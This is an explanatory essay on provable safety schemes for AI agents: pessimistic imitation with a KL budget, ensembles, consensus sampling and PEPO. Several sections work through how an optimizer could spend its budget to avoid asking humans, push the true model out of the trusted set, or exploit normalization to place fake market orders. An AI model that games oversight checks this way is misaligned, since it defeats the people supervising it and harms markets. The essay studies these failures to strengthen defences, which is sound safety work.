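| 10% | 0.105 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 97% | 3.5 |
| 100% | infinite |

Even when θ is 1%, a thousand actions add about 10 nats of KL without gaining any reward. Cohen and colleagues therefore allow the optimizer to choose no action. Its policy is then a semi-distribution, like the imitator's, so it can match the imitator exactly, with a KL of zero, by declining to act with probability θ.

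Designers must then assign a utility to an interrupted run. They can choose any value, but Cohen and colleagues suggest zero, the lowest possible in their setting. This encourages the optimizer to act whenever its KL budget allows.

It also gives the optimizer a reason to use its budget to avoid stopping. In the softer trading example, the imitator assigns each action a probability of 1% and would ask with a probability of 97%. An optimizer with a budget of 5 nats could place one fake order instead of stopping, which would use 4.6 nats. That doesn't violate Theorem 4, because in this version the traders themselves place fake orders 1% of the time.

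Ideally, a person steps in whenever the optimizer doesn't choose an action. Cohen and colleagues cite the 2021 limit on the imitator's questions as encouraging, but its proof relies on the imitator asking with probability exactly θ, so that more disagreement brings more answers. An optimizer that uses its budget to avoid asking gets fewer answers and may leave the disagreement unresolved, so the limit doesn't automatically apply to it.

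### When the optimizer's actions enter the history

Theorem 4 depends on the truth staying in the top set. The 2024 paper states the supporting result for data drawn from the demonstrator, but once the optimizer is running, it chooses many of the actions in the history. The paper doesn't discuss whether the guarantee still holds in that case. The following analysis uses the paper's definitions but is not part of the paper.

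The answer depends on which actions change the weights. The 2024 paper defines the top set by posterior weights given the whole history, and in its appendix every past action counts toward those weights, including the optimizer's. Suppose that after a halt the traders buy or sell with equal probability and never place fake orders. This true hypothesis has a weight of 99%. A rival hypothesis with a weight of 1% predicts that they will buy 17 times in a row and then place fake orders. Let α be 0.001, and let the optimizer buy 17 times:

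1. Both hypotheses start in the top set. The lowest probability for buying is one half, so each purchase adds 0.69 nats.
2. The rival predicted each purchase with certainty, so each one halves the odds of the truth against it. The odds start at 99 to 1 and fall to about 1 to 1,300 after 17 purchases.
3. The weight of the truth is now below 0.001, so it leaves the top set. Only the rival remains.
4. The rival predicts fake orders with certainty, so the optimizer can place them at no further KL.

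The total KL from the pessimistic imitator is 11.8 nats, while the KL from the traders is infinite. No single purchase was unusual, but the imitator updated on all of them as evidence about the traders, and so came to assign more probability to behavior the traders would never show.

So Theorem 4 can fail if every action counts, although some protection remains. If the traders chose all the actions, the probability that the truth ever left the top set would be at most α/w. Until it leaves, the imitator gives no sequence more probability than the traders do, so the probability that it ever leaves is also at most α/w under the imitator. Because this is rare under the base policy, the optimizer has to increase its KL divergence from that policy to make it likely. In the example, α/w is about 1 in 990, so no optimizer with a KL divergence below 6.9 nats could be certain of making the truth leave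 the top set.

Designers could lower α to raise the KL divergence needed for expulsion, but lowering it far enough would be impractical. With a budget of 10 nats, this argument would keep the chance of expulsion below 1% only if α/w were around 10^−437. Almost any hypothesis consistent with the record would then be in the top set, and the agent would have to ask about nearly everything.

Updating only on actions the demonstrator chose is a better repair, and the 2021 imitator already does this. Cohen and colleagues proved there that the truth stays in the top set whether the demonstrator or the imitator is acting. The weights don't change when the imitator acts, so the proof holds however the imitator's actions are chosen, even if an optimizer chooses them. The chance that the truth leaves the top set is at most α/w, however large the KL budget is.

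In the example, 17 purchases would leave the two models' weights at 99% and 1%. For the next action, the true model predicts an ordinary trade and the rival predicts fake orders. The lower of their two probabilities is therefore zero for every action, so the agent has to ask the traders. They buy or sell, which eliminates the rival.

For the repair to work, the agent must use only the recorded history to decide whether to ask. If it could overhear what a trader was about to do, it could ask only when the trader was about to buy, and 17 genuine answers would exclude the true hypothesis just as the agent's own purchases did. The true hypothesis must also describe how the traders respond in situations the optimizer creates, including some that may be unlike anything they have experienced.

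Ortega and colleagues recommend the same rule as a remedy for self-delusion. It takes some work to apply to a language model because the transcript mixes the model's words with everyone else's. Ortega and colleagues report that supervised training can teach a sequence model to treat data either as evidence or as interventions, using a different error signal for each.

### What the proposal costs

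Nobody has tested the proposal, because nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their work and hope for a major industry effort to train such a model. The 2021 paper notes that the imitator becomes computable if its hypotheses are limited to programs that run in linear time, but there are still far too many such programs for this to be practical. In the 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues mention ensembles of models as a possible step, but they have reservations about using them where mistakes could be catastrophic.

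The agent must also sometimes ask for help instead of acting, so people need to be available. How often it asks depends on how cautious its designers make it. When Cohen presented the earlier reward-seeking pessimistic agent on the AI Alignment Forum, a commenter pointed out, as Cohen had acknowledged, that an agent pessimistic enough to be trusted might always defer to its mentor and so be useless.

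A third drawback is that the scheme limits the agent's ability. Cohen and colleagues expect it to allow "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but don't show how to reach the best possible performance. The agent can still exceed its demonstrators by doing reliably what they do only occasionally. Suppose an amateur chess player finds the strongest move one time in ten. An agent that finds it 40 times in a row has a KL of 92 nats from the amateur, who would play such a game once in 10^40 attempts. A KL limit of 92 nats therefore allows superhuman chess made up of moves the amateur sometimes plays.

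Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy that has a similar boundary. Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible reward even with a mediocre mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the optimal one. The result assumes a finite number of situations and hypotheses.

### Useful steps that no demonstrator would take

The objection from the LessWrong discussion also applies to this version. The reader who raised it argued that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves, and that good superhuman behavior requires a more direct definition of good and bad.

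The reader who expected people to be able to extrapolate normal behavior doubted that staying close to an imitator is fundamentally more restrictive than relying on reward. This reader added that normal behavior isn't necessarily safe. The reader who thought that judgments of reward extend further agreed that people would want some limit on such extrapolation, but thought there were many abnormal ways to reach normal ends.

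The chess calculation suggests that these readers disagree about whether the demonstrators would take the useful steps rarely or never. A larger budget can make a rare step common, but no finite budget can do the same for a step they would never take. A cure for malaria might need an experiment that no researcher would think of, and a pessimistic imitator that has learned this about researchers would rule out the experiment, however valuable it was.

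Someone else in the discussion wondered what an uncertain imitator would request from the demonstrator in such cases. By definition, it requests the action the demonstrator would take, rather than approval for a proposed action. A researcher who would welcome the experiment but would never have thought of it therefore responds with a more ordinary one. Designers could choose demonstrators whose job includes reviewing and carrying out an AI's suggestions, so that they might run the experiment. Safety would then depend on how well those people judge suggestions they could not have come up with themselves.

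This is a strong objection to the scheme's usefulness, but it doesn't count against the guarantee. The scheme is meant for cases where designers distrust the reward in unfamiliar situations, and so want to avoid letting the reward justify abnormal means.

### Harms the demonstrators might commit

Theorem 4 guarantees only that the agent is about as safe as if designers had regularized it toward the demonstrators themselves. The agent could still do anything the demonstrators might do, and the optimizer can make it more likely. If a careful trader would panic and sell everything on one day in 10,000, a budget of 9.2 nats is enough to make the agent sell everything for certain whenever that raises its reward. The 92 nats that produced superhuman chess would be enough for an action with probability 10^−40. With a budget that large, regularization therefore protects only against actions that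 the demonstrators would never take, or would take even more rarely.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that if the demonstrators never attempt some harmful act X, and someone can faithfully approximate the imitator, regularization toward it could stop a superhuman planner from doing X. The word "attempt" matters because the KL budget covers actions, not their results. For example, if the demonstrators are traders who sell when prices fall, a thousand agents that do the same could cause a crash that no single trader ever caused or intended.

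People who would never commit a harm unprompted might also commit it after being deceived or pressured. The true hypothesis about them then predicts the harmful action in that situation, so the imitator may allow it. If the demonstrators might themselves take the steps that lead there, such as passing on a misleading rumor, an optimizer could create the situation without ever exceeding its KL budget.

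## Approximating caution with several models that may abstain

Nobody can compute the pessimistic imitator, but developers can train several imitators and act only where they agree. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, Cohen and colleagues would accept such an ensemble as a substitute for the top set only if there were a strong argument that it covers all the relevant modes of the posterior. A mode here is a cluster of hypotheses that fit the record and make similar predictions.

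### What the ensemble has to contain

An ensemble protects as well as the top set only if at least one member gives each harmful action as little probability as the demonstrators would. Designers don't know which hypothesis is true, so they need to include all the plausible ones.

Suppose the traders actually stay out of the market after a halt, but this hypothesis has a weight of 9% and normal trading has a weight of 90%. If designers draw five imitators according to these weights, there is a 59% chance that all five predict normal trading, in which case the agent trades without asking. If the true hypothesis had a weight of one in 1,000, designers would need about 3,000 imitators to have a 95% chance of including it.

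Even this assumes that each imitator is an independent draw from the posterior. Networks that share data and training methods may end up in the same mode, and then adding more of them doesn't help. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same mistake. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

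Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that when four models from different families all agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on a set of mathematics problems, but only 77% and 70% of the time on two harder tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. The errors were exam mistakes rather than harmful actions, but an ensemble that asks for help only when its members disagree would not have asked for help with any of them.

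Choosing the models deliberately can reduce the number needed. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, consider all the policies that match a record of demonstrations. One of these policies acts, and a small set of the others serve as validators. The agent stops as soon as any validator would have acted differently.

For deterministic policies, 20 validators are provably enough to stop at least as early as any given competing policy would in about 95% of the recorded test cases. If we draw the competitor and the 20 validators at random from the same distribution, all 21 are interchangeable, so the competitor is the only one to disagree first at most one time in 21. A result from game theory turns this into a way of choosing validators that works against every competitor. The number of validators needed doesn't depend on how many policies there are or how long the task is.

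The method needs records of the situations the demonstrators faced in the new environment, but not of what they did there. Goel and colleagues give trading as an example, since prices are public but the best traders' orders are not. No such records exist before an exchange's first trading halt, so the method doesn't solve the problem of unprecedented events.

### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) starts from several finished models, some of which may be unsafe. It addresses harm that nobody can detect by inspecting the output, such as a security flaw planted in a long program or a message hidden in an image. The method only requires sampling from each model and calculating the probability each model gives to any output.

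Let k be the number of models, s the number that designers are willing to assume are safe, and R the number of attempts. Nobody needs to know which models are the safe ones. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. Pick a model at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Return y with probability (average of the s smallest) / (average of all k). Otherwise start another round.

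If R rounds pass without an accepted output, the algorithm abstains.

The probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The proof takes four steps:

1. The chance of drawing y in a given round is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average, so the chance that a round returns y is g(y), the average of the s smallest probabilities.
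2. There are at most R rounds, so the total chance of returning y is at most R × g(y).
3. The average of the s smallest probabilities can't exceed the average over any particular s models. So g(y) is at most the average probability that the s safest models give to y.
4. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs gives the bound.

Designers never have to list the unsafe outputs, because the inequality holds for any set of them.

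Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all outputs. Z is the probability that a single round returns an output, so the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. Z is large when the models give similar probabilities to the same outputs.

### Three models, one of them unsafe

Suppose three models choose what to do after a halt: trade as usual (A), stay out (B) or place fake orders (X). The first two models are safe, apart from a small chance of choosing X, and the third is unsafe. Let s be 2.

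| | A | B | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 19.9% | 0.1% |
| Model 2 | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| Model 3 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Average of all three | 50% | 19.9% | 30.1% |
| Average of the two smallest | 35% | 9.95% | 0.1% |
| Chance of acceptance | 70% | 50% | 0.3% |

Picking a model at random and following it would lead to fake orders 30% of the time. Consensus sampling draws X just as often but almost always rejects it, because the first two models would hardly ever have produced it. Z is the sum of the second-to-last row, about 0.45:

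| Rounds (R) | Chance of abstaining | Chance of X | Proven limit on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.21% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 0.22% | 1% |

The guarantee covers a single decision, and Kalai and colleagues warn that risk accumulates over repeated calls. With five rounds per decision, the probability of at least one fake order in 1,000 independent decisions would be 88%, compared with 63% for either safe model on its own.

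### Tests, and the problem of overlap

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B. Two of the three sources generated images normally. The third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each image, and a decoder could recover the number every time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned an image with a hidden number, while choosing a source at random would return one a third of the time. The abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four rounds.

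The paper describes this experiment as a sanity check, and the setup was favorable. The two normal sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The third gave probability 1 to its own image and zero to everything else. Z is therefore about one half, which predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6% for one to four rounds, roughly matching the observed rates. With only 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe rate extends to 12%.

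Separately trained language models are a harder case because a long answer can be worded in so many ways that two harmless models may give very different probabilities to any particular wording. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation and cite earlier experiments in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which was also the source of their algorithm.

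To stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text, Vyas and colleagues split the training data in two and trained a model on each half. If a work appears in only one half, the model for the other half was not trained on it. They then gave each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities and divided by the total, Z, so that the probabilities sum to one. The combined model is at most 1/Z times as likely to copy the work as the model that was not trained on it. It also predicted text slightly better than either original model.

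For language models with 350 million parameters, the average bound on this loosening was 0.228 bits per token. If it added up across tokens, the guarantee would loosen by about 23 bits over a 100-token answer, a factor of 7 million. This may still be acceptable for copyright, because the chance of copying a passage by accident falls much faster with its length. But the guarantee would be far too loose for a short harmful action at the end of a long answer, if a safe model took that action one time in a million.

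Splitting the data also removes the influence of something that only one model has seen, so it doesn't address the imitators' errors after a halt, which come from something none of them has seen. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the copyright guarantee and still enable word-for-word copying, and notes that the guarantee offers no protection against a series of prompts.

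Kalai and colleagues expect the models to overlap more when the range of answers is narrow, as in a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. An agent that chooses from a short list of trades would have a narrow range at each step. For longer outputs, they suggest steering all the models toward the style of one small, trusted model, for instance by having large models supply short hints that the small model turns into an answer.

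### Doing away with abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents a variant that always answers. If all R rounds fail, it takes the few rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance and returns the one whose k − s highest model probabilities have the largest sum.

The proof assumes that most of the models are safe and that Z is above zero. The risk is then at most R times the safe models' average risk, plus a term for the cases where every round failed. This term is at most (1 − Z)^R, which is exactly the rate at which the original algorithm would have abstained. The term is treated as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows, but if the models overlap by only one part in a million, (1 − Z)^R is still above 99.99% after ten rounds.

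In the tests, the original algorithm abstained about 72% of the time when most models were safe. The paper reports a "safe rate", the share of cases in which a safe model produced the answer, so abstentions count against it. The variant raised this rate from 20% to 83%. Unsafe models produced the remaining answers, in about 8% of cases under the original algorithm and 17% under the variant. Among the answers actually given, the variant did better, with 83% from safe models instead of 72%. Whether the variant is an improvement therefore depends on whether abstaining counts as a failure, which it shouldn't for an agent whose mistakes could be catastrophic. The tests also used simulated unsafe models, made by altering the probabilities of ordinary ones.

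### How close this comes to the pessimistic imitator

Consensus sampling and the pessimistic imitator both discount actions that only some models favor, and both can decline to act. They coincide when s = 1 and consensus sampling runs for a single round. It then returns each action with the lowest probability that any model gives it, and abstains with the remaining probability. This is the minimum rule with the ensemble in place of the top set, and the abstention rate is the query probability.

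The main difference is that consensus sampling has no posterior, so unlike Cohen and colleagues' imitator, it can't learn from the demonstrator's answers. Unless someone retrains them, the models in a fixed ensemble will keep disagreeing in the same way after each halt, however often the traders have shown what to do.

The choice of s also changes what designers must assume. With s = 1, the risk bound requires only one safe model, but any model can block an action, so one malicious model can force the algorithm to abstain every time. A larger s prevents one model from blocking everything, but the bound is then useful only if at least s models are safe.

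### A KL budget toward the consensus

Kalai and colleagues designed their method to produce outputs, not to serve as a base policy for an optimizer. The following derivation, which is not in their paper, uses their definitions to work out what a KL budget would guarantee if designers did use the method as a base policy.

When s = k, the consensus distribution is the plain average of the models. If designers average over whole episodes, this is a Bayesian mixture in which each model has a weight of 1/k. An optimizer can then follow any model, including the unsafe one, for a whole episode at a total KL of at most ln k, or about 1.1 nats for three models. A KL budget measured against this average therefore gives almost no protection.

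When s = 1, the distribution is the minimum divided by its total Z. For any proposed policy and any model in the ensemble:

1. The minimum is no larger than the model's own probability, so consensus(y) ≤ model(y)/Z.
2. It follows that ln( proposed(y)/model(y) ) ≤ ln( proposed(y)/consensus(y) ) + ln(1/Z).
3. Averaging over the outputs of the proposed policy gives KL(proposed||model) ≤ KL(proposed||consensus) + ln(1/Z).

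A policy within b nats of the consensus is thus within b + ln(1/Z) nats of every model. If one of the models matched the demonstrators exactly, the policy would be that close to them too. If that model instead gave some actions up to c times the demonstrators' probability, the limit would rise by ln c. There is no guarantee without such a model, which is another form of Cohen and colleagues' condition about modes.

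The term ln(1/Z) is the price of normalizing, that is, of scaling the probabilities up until they sum to one. Cohen and colleagues avoid it by leaving the minimum as it is and letting the optimizer decline to act. In the example with three models, normalizing matters a great deal:

| Base policy | Probability of X | KL to make X certain (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average (s = 3) | 30% | 1.2 |
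| Geometric mean, normalized | 2.6% | 3.7 |
| Minimum (s = 1), normalized | 1.0% | 4.6 |
| Two smallest (s = 2), normalized | 0.22% | 6.1 |
| Minimum, not normalized | 0.1% | 6.9 |

The three models agree so little that their minimum probabilities add up to only 10%. Scaling these to total 100% makes fake orders ten times as likely as under either safe model. The version with s = 2 does better because the unsafe model can't block B, which leaves more probability on ordinary actions.

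The table includes the geometric mean because designers might penalize the agent separately for departing from each model. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that a weighted sum of these penalties equals, up to a constant, a single penalty for departing from the models' normalized geometric mean. This mean gives an action zero probability if any model does, but higher probabilities from other models can partly offset a low one.

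If designers take the minimum afresh at every step, normalizing adds another ln(1/Z) each time to the bound on the agent's divergence from each model, so the bound loosens over an episode. Vyas and colleagues measured an average of 0.228 bits (0.16 nats) per token, and at that rate 1,000 tokens would add 158 nats. A budget of 10 nats would then guarantee only that the agent stays within 168 nats of each model. An optimizer might loosen the bound further by steering toward situations where the models disagree most, since Z is smallest there.

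### Training with a minimum in 2026

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) presents PEPO, a method that also trains language models with a minimum over an ensemble, but uses the minimum for a different purpose. PEPO builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

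PEPO divides the comparisons into disjoint subsets and, for each subset, trains a separate small add-on to the same starting model. The final policy gives each response the lowest adjusted probability that any of the resulting models gives it, then normalizes. To sample from this policy, the program draws a response from one model and accepts it with a probability that depends on how far the minimum is below that model's own value. The less the models agree, the more draws this takes. PEPO consistently improved on ordinary DPO in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and it also performed well with 34 billion.

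The minimum acts as a pessimistic reward here. The KL penalty still uses the ordinary starting model as its reference, so an action to which this model assigns too much probability has the same low KL as before. The ensemble members all start from that model, so they may also share its errors about situations the comparisons don't cover.
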